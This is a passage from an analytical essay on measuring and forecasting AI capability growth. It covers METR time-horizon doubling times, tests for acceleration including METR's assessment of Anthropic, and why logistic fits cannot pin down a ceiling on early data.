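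That single jump is weak evidence of the doubling time. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the two central estimates imply a doubling time of about two months. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is about the same as Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, which would mean no growth, while the upper end would mean a doubling about every three weeks. Cotra does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long people need for them. METR has since labelled all TH1.1 values above 16 hours unreliable.

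Kinniment and colleagues meant their November 2026 update to extend the range, and they added in its full title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America, in a second-hand account of the update, gives the doubling time on the original plot as four months, whereas Kwa and colleagues' headline figure was seven. Four months is close to METR's figures for recent years, so a doubling time quoted without the years it covers can be wrong by almost a factor of two.

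### A worked example

The simplest way to get a doubling time is to take two models, count the doublings between them and divide the number of days by that count. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023 and has a TH1.1 horizon of 3.5 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 986 days later, on 24 November 2025, with a horizon of 320 minutes. The horizon grew by a factor of 91.4, which is 6.51 doublings (log₂ 91.4). Dividing 986 by 6.51 gives a doubling time of about 151 days.

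If we start instead from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025 with a horizon of 60 minutes, the horizon doubles 2.4 times in 273 days, or about once every 113 days. Starting from o3, which was released only seven weeks later but has a horizon of 121 minutes, gives a doubling time of about 158 days. An unusually good starting model lengthens the estimated doubling time, and an unusually good final model shortens it.

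An error of this kind in one horizon changes the doubling time more over a short period, because there are fewer doublings to spread it over. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. With GPT-4 as a fixed starting point, the ends of this interval give doubling times of 176 and 128 days. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the starting point, they give 182 and 76 days. These ranges are somewhat too wide, because errors from the choice of tasks tend to affect both models in the same direction. The March 2026 correction also has a larger effect over the shorter period. A 20% cut to Claude Opus 4.5's horizon alone would lengthen the doubling time from 151 to 159 days when measured from GPT-4, but from 113 to 130 days when measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

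A regression also uses the models in between. The six models below are from METR's January 2026 estimates, and each has a longer horizon than the one before.

| Model | Release date | Days since GPT-4 | Horizon in minutes | log₂ of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.81 |
| GPT-4 1106 (an update) | 6 November 2023 | 237 | 3.6 | 1.85 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 713 | 60 | 5.91 |
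| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 764 | 121 | 6.92 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 877 | 214 | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 986 | 320 | 8.32 |

The average date is day 596 and the average logarithm is 5.42. To find the slope, we multiply each model's difference from the average date by its difference from the average logarithm. The six products add up to about 5,528, and the squared differences from the average date add up to about 757,000. Dividing the first sum by the second gives 0.0073 doublings per day, or a doubling time of 137 days. METR's fit, which includes more models from the same period, gives 131 days.

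The line fitted to these six points has an R² of 0.96, although the horizon hardly grew between the first two models. The line predicts a horizon of seven minutes for GPT-4 1106, almost twice the model's estimated horizon. An exponential can therefore fit very well even when the data include eight months without measurable progress.

The rule for choosing frontier models can also affect the doubling time. GPT-4 1106 counts as a record only because its estimated horizon is six seconds longer than GPT-4's, far too small a difference to be meaningful given its interval of 1.6 to 7.5 minutes. If its estimate had been shorter than GPT-4's, the rule would have excluded it, and the doubling time for the other five models would be 151 days instead of 137.

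More seriously, the frontier rule can hide a plateau. The regression includes only models that set a record, so if no model set one for a year, the fitted line would stay exactly as steep as before. The next record would make the line less steep, but during a real plateau there might not be one. A doubling time fitted to record-setting models therefore has to be read together with the time since the last record.

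The estimated doubling time depends on the tasks, even when the models stay the same. On the older TH1 tasks, GPT-4 has a horizon of 5.4 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 has one of 289 minutes, which gives a doubling time of 172 days instead of the 151 days on the newer tasks. Kwa and colleagues found a larger difference when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The horizon there doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024.

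Kwa and colleagues traced at least part of this difference to the estimates of how long tasks take people. SWE-bench Verified relies on estimates for an engineer already familiar with the code. They put the easiest tasks, labelled as taking under 15 minutes, at about four minutes each, but people without that familiarity averaged 33 minutes on the four they tried. For tasks labelled as one to four hours, the estimates were about right. Weaker models mostly solve easy tasks, so their horizons came out far too short, while those of stronger models changed less, which made growth look faster than it was. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and more than six minutes on METR's tasks, but o1's was slightly longer on SWE-bench Verified.

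### Other domains

AI is unusually well suited to software tasks, so the trend there might not hold in other domains. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks, including science questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming, computer use and video understanding. It also made a separate estimate for Tesla's self-driving software.

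Most of these benchmarks publish only an overall score for each model, so METR had to infer the model's horizon from that score. It estimated how long each task takes people and assumed that the success rate falls with task length about as steeply as on its own tasks. Each possible horizon then implies a chance of success on every task, and the average of these chances is the predicted overall score. METR chose the horizon at which the predicted score matched the real one. For multiple-choice questions, it also allowed for lucky guesses. Where benchmarks published results for individual tasks, or separately for easy and hard ones, METR could estimate the steepness as well as the horizon.

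| Domain | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | measured by a different method | about 20 months |

METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. Computer use trailed the software and reasoning domains by about two years but was improving at a similar rate. The main comparison excludes video understanding, where length barely predicts success.

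These results make it unlikely that the rapid growth is peculiar to METR's own tasks, but they are much weaker evidence that the growth is exponential. At Tesla's rate of 0.6 doublings a year, three years of data would cover fewer than two doublings. Over that range, an exponential and a straight line with the same end points differ by at most about a fifth, which noise could easily hide.

The growth rates are also uncertain. METR found that a wrong assumption about how steeply success falls with task length could distort a trend. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, success falls much more steeply than on METR's tasks, so a high overall score means that a model's horizon is only somewhat longer than the typical problem. By assuming the gentler decline, METR's method converted the same score into a much longer horizon and overstated the growth. Gaps in the data can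 also make growth look too fast. The LiveCodeBench data starts with Claude 3 Haiku and omits the stronger Claude 3 Opus, which would probably have raised the starting point and made the trend less steep.

The human times are often rough too. For the mathematics contest, METR estimated how a test-taker should divide 180 minutes among 15 questions rather than timing people. The choice of domains may matter even more. METR suspects that people tend to build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon, which would leave slow-moving areas out of the sample. Self-driving was the only domain METR measured without a benchmark, and it also improved the slowest.

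## Testing whether growth has sped up

Doubling times have been shorter in recent years, which suggests that the line on METR's logarithmic chart bends upward. Forecasts depend on the kind of bend.

### Three kinds of bend

The slope may change on a particular date, for instance when developers adopt a better training method, and then stay at the new value. The line may instead jump once and continue at its old slope. Or the doubling time may keep shrinking, so that the line curves upward with no single break. The invented scores below are on an index like the ECI, and the break comes just after year 2.

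| Kind of bend | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 2.5 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope doubles | 120 | 135 | 150 | 165 | 180 | 210 | 240 |
| One jump of 15 points | 120 | 135 | 150 | 173 | 180 | 195 | 210 |
| Slope keeps rising | 120 | 130 | 150 | 164 | 180 | 220 | 270 |

All three series reach 150 in year 2 and 180 in year 3. Two years later, the highest is 60 points above the lowest. At 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, this gap is twelve doublings, or a factor of about 4,000. Models released soon after the break are the most useful for spotting a jump, because a jump has its full effect at once, while the effect of a steeper slope builds over time.

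Segmented regression is the standard way to separate a jump from a change of slope. It fits

y = a + b·t + J·D + c·(t − τ)·D,

where y is the index score or the logarithm of the horizon, t is the date and τ is the date of the break. D is 0 before the break and 1 after it. The old slope is b, the size of the jump is J, and c is the change in slope. A pure jump gives a c near zero, and a pure change of slope gives a J near zero. To test for a continuous bend, one can drop the two terms with D, add a curved term such as q·t², and see which version better predicts models left out of the fit.

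Many analyses leave out J, which can make a jump look like an acceleration. Suppose a company releases seven models, one every six months, and their scores rise by 15 points a year. The last two models also get a one-time boost of 6 points. If we fit a line that may bend at year 2 but may not jump, its slope rises from 15.4 to 21.4 points a year. The company seems to have sped up by 39%, although its underlying rate never changed. With J in the formula, the regression finds the 6-point jump and no change of slope. But it needs enough models to do this reliably, because with only two after the break, some choice of J and c will always fit both scores exactly, including any noise.

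Choosing the break date after looking at the data makes false alarms more likely. If analysts fix the date in advance, a test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when growth is steady. If they try ten dates and report the best one, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40% if the tests were independent. Tests of neighbouring dates overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. The search also exaggerates the size of the change, because it tends to pick dates where noise makes the change look large. To correct for this, analysts can simulate thousands of straight lines with the same amount of noise, search each for its best break, and count how often that break is at least as strong as the one in the real data. They can also wait for new models and see whether the bent line predicts their results.

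### Epoch AI's break in 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted a line with one bend to the best ECI scores and put the bend in April 2024. The best scores rose about 8 points a year before the bend and about 15 points a year after it, which is about 90% faster.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the speed-up more thoroughly by comparing eight growth curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. The curves included a straight line, a line with one bend, a hyperbola and several smoother curves. Epoch AI used a computer to choose the date of the bend, and kept the bend only if it improved the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. Under this criterion, a bend in a series of 20 models has to cut the squared errors by about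 a quarter.

Epoch AI ranked the curves by how well they predicted later scores. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the process. A curve that bends only to fit noise will usually do badly on this test. Epoch AI also tried four ways of selecting and dating the scores, including one that prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress, and its broad conclusions stayed the same.

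On three of the four measures, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for models trained to reason step by step and one for all others. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others, so the 2024 bend probably combined a jump with a change of slope. Several other upward curves predicted almost as well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

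Splitting the models by type avoids a search for the best date, but it does not fully remove the problem of hindsight, because Epoch AI chose the split after reasoning models had already done well.

The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each of its tasks and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The measures that did speed up all concern programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Progress on other kinds of task may not have accelerated as much.

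The best public ECI scores have since kept rising at about the same rate, 14 to 16 points a year. The public data therefore show one speed-up, in 2024, and no clear second one.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The main evidence for a second speed-up is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026 after METR had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

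METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post that reworks METR's chart, gives the new trend as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before. If AECI points convert to hours as ECI points do, the time horizon of Anthropic's models now doubles about every two months instead of every four.

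METR's comparison period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so nearly all of it comes after Epoch AI's break. The doubled rate is therefore twice a rate that was already historically fast.

Part of the result depends on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 in its Haiku 5.5 documentation. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models.

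A comparison that mixes public and internal models needs to date them consistently. With a trend of 29 points a year, dating a model two months earlier raises it almost 5 points relative to the trend. A series that used release dates for old models and end-of-training dates for new ones would show a jump even if progress were steady.

METR calls its estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate also ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on METR's analysis choices. This range is wider than the 95% interval, and at its lower end there is hardly any speed-up.

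METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which would have been another possible explanation. It also relied on interviews and surveys. In informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. According to Infobae, METR gave these answers little weight because employees put little effort into them and because individual productivity differs from the speed of the whole company.

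METR believes that factors other than AI played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. Researchers at Anthropic still direct the work and mostly use AI models as assistants.

Readers cannot check much of this because of Anthropic's redactions. METR states that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its team also disagreed about some of the findings, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the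 research.

### Was it a jump, a catch-up or more staff?

In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than its Opus models. By Anthropic's fit, the first of them, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, while Opus 4.7, released later, scored only 1 point above it. A larger model could produce a one-time jump like this without any lasting change in the pace of research. As the invented example showed, a jump of about 6 points near the end of a short series can look like a substantial acceleration.

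METR's reply relies on internal, unreleased models. thezvi accepts that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a jump at Mythos and no other change. But the unreleased models kept improving too fast after Mythos for a single jump to explain their progress.

A jump combined with a smaller change of slope is harder to rule out. When dprkay allowed for both, the slope after Mythos was 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the model, raised the figure to 1.69. Both figures are well within METR's range of uncertainty. The two analyses also nearly agree on the current pace, since dprkay puts the Mythos models' trend at 27 to 29 points a year and METR puts it at 29. They differ mainly on the rate before Mythos, and so on how much of the recent gain will be repeated.

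The Opus models have lately improved faster than the Mythos models, by about 35 points a year. The two trends can't both continue, because the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos ones. dprkay suspects that Anthropic is using Mythos to train the Opus models, in which case they would catch up quickly and then slow down. This cannot fully explain the faster growth, because the strongest recent Opus-sized models are already close to the Mythos trend.

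Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considers possible. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case its own scores may be the better guide. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

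The record across several companies can speed up even if no single company does. Suppose one company is at 150 points and gains 14 a year, while another is at 145 and gains 20. After ten months the second company takes the lead, and the slope of the record rises from 14 to 20. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a similar effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share increased, the combined growth of the leading AI companies rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in early 2026. This effect can't explain METR's figure of 1.9, which covers only one company, but it could account for part of the 1.4.

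Another possibility is that Anthropic put more into research. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows by 50% to 100% a year, and points out that two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's assessment named hiring as one of the biggest factors. But growth at a steady rate would produce steady progress, so hiring would explain the bend only if it had also sped up or if each new researcher now contributed more. METR's evidence on training compute does not settle this, and its estimate of 80% leaves only a modest role for everything except AI. One of the quoted researchers preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

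The AECI may also overstate wider progress because it measures tasks that are easy to check, which AI developers can train for directly. It may also be misleading because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. On the other hand, METR may have underestimated the acceleration if AI has recently taken over more of the research. dprkay guesses that Anthropic progressed at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently. Such a series of ever steeper lines would be hard to distinguish from a smooth curve.

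### The case for ever-shorter doublings

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, expects the doubling time to keep shrinking, partly because of the skills that long tasks require. An agent has to learn to plan, keep track of its work and recover from mistakes to go from one-hour tasks to one-day tasks. Going from one-year projects to two-year projects may take hardly any new skills, because a person who can manage the shorter project can usually manage the longer one. If each doubling of the horizon requires less improvement than the last, steady improvement will keep shortening the doubling time.

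Suppose that the next doubling takes 4 months and that each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings last 4, 3.6, 3.24 and 2.92 months, and so on. The first n of them take

4 + 4(0.9) + 4(0.9)² + … = 40 · (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero and the total approaches 40 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours and counts a month of work as 167 hours.

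| Doublings | Horizon | Months needed if every doubling takes 4 months | Months needed if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 hours | 4 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 128 hours | 12 | 10.8 |
| 5 | about 3 months | 20 | 16.4 |
| 10 | about 8 years | 40 | 26.1 |
| 20 | about 8,000 years | 80 | 35.1 |
| no limit | infinite | never | 40 |

These dates lie exactly on a hyperbolic curve like the one introduced earlier, with T = 40 months and m ≈ 6.6. The AI Futures Project treats very long horizons mainly as a sign that AI could take over AI research, and an infinite horizon would not mean unlimited ability here either.

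The group's other reason is that AI speeds up its own development, which could shorten the doubling time even if every doubling required the same amount of improvement. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this process into three steps: better models do more research work, this work increases the total research effort, and the added effort produces better models. Progress keeps accelerating only if the gains are still large enough after all three steps.

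METR's assessment made the group more confident in this process. According to thezvi, Kokotajlo had put the chance of progress accelerating as it did at only about 4%. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Lifland calculates that, if METR is right, AI is speeding up research five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Members of the group now see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. thezvi also expects faster progress but puts the chance of an AI taking over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

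### Reasons to doubt a finite date

The final date depends heavily on how fast the doubling times shrink, which is very hard to measure. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, the total is 40 months. At 15% it is 27 months, at 5% it is 80 months, and at 2% it is more than sixteen years. If the doubling times do not shrink, there is no final date. The first three doublings take 10.8 months at a shrinkage of 10% and 12 months at zero, a difference of only 1.2 months. An error of a factor of two in one model's horizon, which is common, shifts the apparent date of a doubling by about four months.

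The steady rise of public ECI scores since 2024 is evidence against rapidly shrinking doubling times over that period. Under the assumptions in the example, the index would gain about 43 points in two years (8.7 doublings at 5 points each), and its growth rate would rise from 14 points a year to about 36. The public frontier has instead gained about 14 to 16 points a year throughout, or roughly 30 points in two years. The conversion from index points to hours is approximate, and the AI Futures Project may still be right that the main acceleration is only beginning. But its claim then rests largely on Anthropic's internal models and on predictions about research that AI has not yet done.

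The argument about skills is also uncertain. In Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, doublings beyond 30 minutes required more improvement than the ones just before them, the opposite of what the argument predicts. Doublings could still become easier beyond 30 hours, but long projects may also bring new difficulties, such as choosing worthwhile goals and learning from slow or ambiguous results.

Computing power could also limit the feedback between AI and AI research. Researchers need it to run experiments, and extra AI workers may have to wait for the same machines. Davidson argues that METR's finding rules out the strongest version of this objection, because progress roughly doubled in speed without any faster growth in compute. The finding does not rule out a limit that appears later. The staff polls are weak evidence of such a limit. Employees reported becoming twelve times as productive while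 the company's progress only doubled, so most of any individual gain did not reach the final models. METR foresaw no major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it changed its mind several times and has little confidence in that conclusion.

Some of the recent acceleration may come from rapid increases in the share of compute used for reinforcement learning, which can grow tenfold only while it is small. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable fraction of all compute. Capability growth would then look super-exponential while the share was rising quickly and later return to the older, slower trend.

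Davidson considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Even if it does not, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast. On a logarithmic chart, the slope would change once more. To distinguish this from continuous acceleration, we would have to see whether the doubling time settles at its new value or keeps shrinking. In the example of continuous acceleration above, it would fall from about 4 months to about 1.7 within two years and continue to shrink.

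## Fitting a logistic curve and estimating its ceiling

An exponential curve has two unknowns, a starting level and a growth rate. A logistic curve adds a third, the ceiling K. K matters most to anyone who expects a plateau, but data from the early part of the curve contain very little information about it.

### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

The log slope of a logistic curve is r(1 − h/K), so its doubling time at any moment is

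T = T₀/(1 − h/K),

where T₀ is the doubling time at the very start.

| Horizon as a share of the ceiling | Doubling time compared with the early one | Doubling time if the early one was 4 months | Growth still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 times | 4.0 months | 100-fold |
| 10% | 1.11 times | 4.4 months | 10-fold |
| 25% | 1.33 times | 5.3 months | 4-fold |
| 50% (inflection) | 2 times | 8 months | 2-fold |
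| 75% | 4 times | 16 months | 1.33-fold |
| 90% | 10 times | 40 months | 1.11-fold |

If we knew both doubling times exactly, we could calculate the ceiling as K = h/(1 − T₀/T). Suppose the horizon h is 2 hours, the original doubling time T₀ was 4 months and the current doubling time T is 4.44 months. The ceiling is then 20 hours. But METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 extends about 20% either side of its estimate. If the current doubling time is 20% longer than 4.44 months, the ceiling is 8 hours. If it is 20% shorter, growth has not slowed, and there may be no ceiling.

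A later inflection can also offset a higher ceiling. Early on, the curve is almost exactly h = K · e^(r(t − t₀)), where h is the horizon, K is the ceiling and t₀ is the date of the inflection. Doubling K and moving t₀ later by one doubling time leaves this expression unchanged. If the horizon doubles every four months, a curve with a ceiling a thousand times as high and an inflection about 40 months later looks almost the same in the early data.

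A logistic curve falls below its original exponential by a fraction equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. When the horizon is at a fifth of its ceiling, it is a fifth lower than the exponential would give. Even at the inflection point, it is half what the exponential would give, a gap of only one doubling. The error in a single model's horizon can be that large.

Kwa and colleagues make the same point in their appendix on alternative curves. They argue that the start of any logistic looks very similar to an exponential, and that without evidence that the horizon is levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict" when or whether it will plateau. Ge and colleagues attribute a stronger claim to METR, that a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve, here a logistic) puts the inflection far in the future, but the current version of METR's appendix contains no such estimate. The difference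 matters because a distant inflection would count against an early plateau, which the appendix's argument leaves possible.

The formula can be used to check claims that the inflection has already passed. From the inflection onwards, the doubling time of a logistic is at least twice the early one. If the horizon used to double every seven months and the inflection has passed, doubling must now take at least fourteen months.

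Passing this check would not prove that there is a ceiling. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026), a study of epidemic curves, includes a growth model that slows down without one:

dC/dt = r · C^p,

where C is the number of cases so far and p lies between 0 and 1. With p = 1 this is an exponential. With p = 0.9, every doubling takes about 7% longer than the last. After ten doublings, the doubling time is twice what it was, but growth never stops.

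The check also applies only to logistic curves. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes an S-curve that grows exactly exponentially up to half its ceiling and then slows. Its doubling time at the inflection point is therefore the same as at the start. Even an infinite number of perfectly accurate measurements from before that point could not distinguish a ceiling of 5 from a ceiling of 500. Three perfect measurements would be enough to determine a curve already known to be logistic.

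### How uncertain logistic fits are

A common rule of thumb comes from simulations by Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis, who generated S-curves with known ceilings, added noise and checked how well a logistic fit recovered the ceiling. Based on some 35,000 such fits, Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, reports that the error in the ceiling is below 20% with 90% confidence if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, puts the confidence at 95% for much the same conditions.

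METR's data do not meet these conditions. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from about half the central estimate to more than twice it, an error many times larger than 10%. The rule is also circular unless the analyst knows the ceiling from another source, because checking whether the data cover half the curve requires knowing the ceiling. A fit that puts the ceiling too low will make the data appear to cover more of the curve than they do.

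Logistic fits tend to put the ceiling too low. Modis, who estimated in 2007 that he had made 15,000 to 20,000 of them, warns that the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. One reason is that a logistic can bend only downward on a logarithmic chart, so it can bend to fit recent points that happen to be low but not ones that happen to be high.

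To compensate, Modis fits the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeps the fit with the highest ceiling, usually one that gives recent points more weight. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, which he considered within the expected error. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, recommends the same remedy and cites the view that no estimate of the ceiling is trustworthy before the curve reaches its midpoint.

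*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) estimated the growth rate and ceiling of a simulated logistic curve from its early and middle stages, and found that an extremely wide range of ceilings fit the data. Sandberg and colleagues explain that, in general, early measurements are sensitive to the growth rate and hardly at all to the ceiling, while the reverse is true after the inflection point.

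Sandberg and colleagues also repeatedly fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic as it unfolded. Until the epidemic reached its inflection point, each new fit placed that point close to the date the forecast was made. Early estimates of the ceiling also tend to be about twice the current level. They therefore recommend treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, at least when the forces slowing growth strengthen steadily from the start, as they do in a logistic curve.

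Real forecasts have failed in the same way. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 fitted a logistic curve to Covid-19 cases and predicted a total of 14.12 million infections worldwide. By September 2021, when Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the number was at least ten times as high. Forecasters have also repeatedly and wrongly predicted an imminent peak in world oil production, even though the supply of oil is finite.

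Knowledge from outside the data can help estimate the ceiling. For example, an epidemic cannot infect more people than the population contains. Nobody has established a comparable limit for time horizons, and the definition of the measure allows them to be infinite.

### The case for a passed inflection

Ge and colleagues, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, make the fair complaint that METR showed results for only two alternatives to the exponential, the straight line and the hyperbola. They fitted a single logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, five and a half months before the last model in the data.

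They then suggested why growth might have looked exponential up to that point. In their account, base models (language models before any training in step-by-step reasoning) improved exponentially as developers scaled up data and model size, until further scaling became too expensive and progress flattened. A second burst of progress began in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. New technologies often improve fastest just after their introduction, so the rapid gains of 2025 may not last.

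Their two-part model expresses this as

h = γ₁ · B · (1 + γ₂ · R),

where B is the capability of base models and R the quality of reasoning. Each follows its own logistic curve over time, R counts only for models that use reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of the contributions. The fit puts the inflection for base models at 21 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview, and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026.

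Ge and colleagues compared several curves by their mean squared error, the average squared difference between a curve and METR's estimates. The errors must be in squared minutes, because if they were in squared hours or squared seconds, METR's exponential would be off by 18 hours or 18 seconds on average.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss | What the fitting procedure optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
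| Single logistic | 27 | 5 minutes | squared error in minutes |
| Two-part model, logistic parts | 204 | 14 minutes | probability of the observed successes and failures |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes | squared error in the logarithm of minutes |
| Two-part model, flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 minutes | probability of the observed successes and failures |
| Two-part model, exponential parts | 2,875 | 54 minutes | probability of the observed successes and failures |

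Ge and colleagues describe the result as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast. They accept that continued exponential growth is also plausible, that the data alone cannot rule out either possibility, and that judging whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning requires knowledge of the field. *Position*, the version for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, still disclaims a rigorous forecast and calls for better ways of evaluating AI forecasts. But its subtitle is "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", and both versions say in their abstracts that the data do not support exponential growth.

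A good exponential fit to data up to 2025 cannot exclude a plateau in 2027, because the early part of a logistic curve is nearly exponential. The stronger claim, that the inflection has already passed, depends on the fits.

### What the errors measure

The single logistic's low error is much weaker evidence than it appears, because measuring errors in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the longest horizons. GPT-4's horizon on the TH1 tasks is 5.4 minutes, so predicting zero for GPT-4 adds no more to the total error than missing GPT-5's horizon by 4%. METR measured errors in logarithms, which gives a miss by a factor of two the same weight at every horizon length.

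For example, one logistic that passes through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute horizon in February 2025 has a ceiling of 200 minutes, an inflection on 6 June 2025 and an early doubling time of 81 days. For GPT-4 in March 2023, it gives a horizon of 11 seconds. That is too low by only five minutes, but by nearly five doublings on METR's logarithmic chart. A logistic can therefore fit the 2025 data closely when the error is measured in minutes and still be badly wrong about earlier models.

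The comparison would favour a logistic even if growth were exactly exponential. A logistic with a very high ceiling is practically an exponential, so the best logistic can never fit worse than the best exponential when both are fitted by minimising the same error. METR also fitted its curve by minimising a different error from the one in the table, so an exponential fitted directly to the minutes would score better than 340.

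The fitting procedure can greatly affect a model's error. The two-part model with exponential parts becomes a plain exponential like METR's when γ₂ is zero, so it could have matched METR's error of 340. Its error was 2,875 because it was optimised for something other than this error, so the poor score is not evidence against exponential growth. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the different procedures make these comparisons unfair, and that they tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it.

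### Growth rates in the two-part model

The earlier theorem about products of logistics applies to a simpler model than the two-part one. The log slope of a pure product of logistics can only fall, so its doubling time can only lengthen. A pure product therefore cannot explain METR's estimates on the TH1 tasks, where the doubling time shortened from 196 days for models since 2019 to 109 days for models since 2024.

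In the two-part model, the log slope can rise and then fall because of the 1 in the factor 1 + γ₂ · R. While R is tiny, the factor stays close to 1 and reasoning hardly affects growth. As R grows, reasoning starts to make a difference and the log slope rises. The slope later falls as R levels off.

Suppose reasoning eventually makes horizons ten times as long, so that γ₂ is 9. Reasoning then adds most to the log slope when R has reached about 24% of its ceiling and horizons are a little over three times as long as they would be without reasoning. Reasoning therefore speeds up proportional growth most well before R reaches its inflection point. The acceleration of 2024 is compatible with the two-part model, and Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models improved along a separate, steeper line supports the model's premise.

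### Comparing the fitted ceiling with later models

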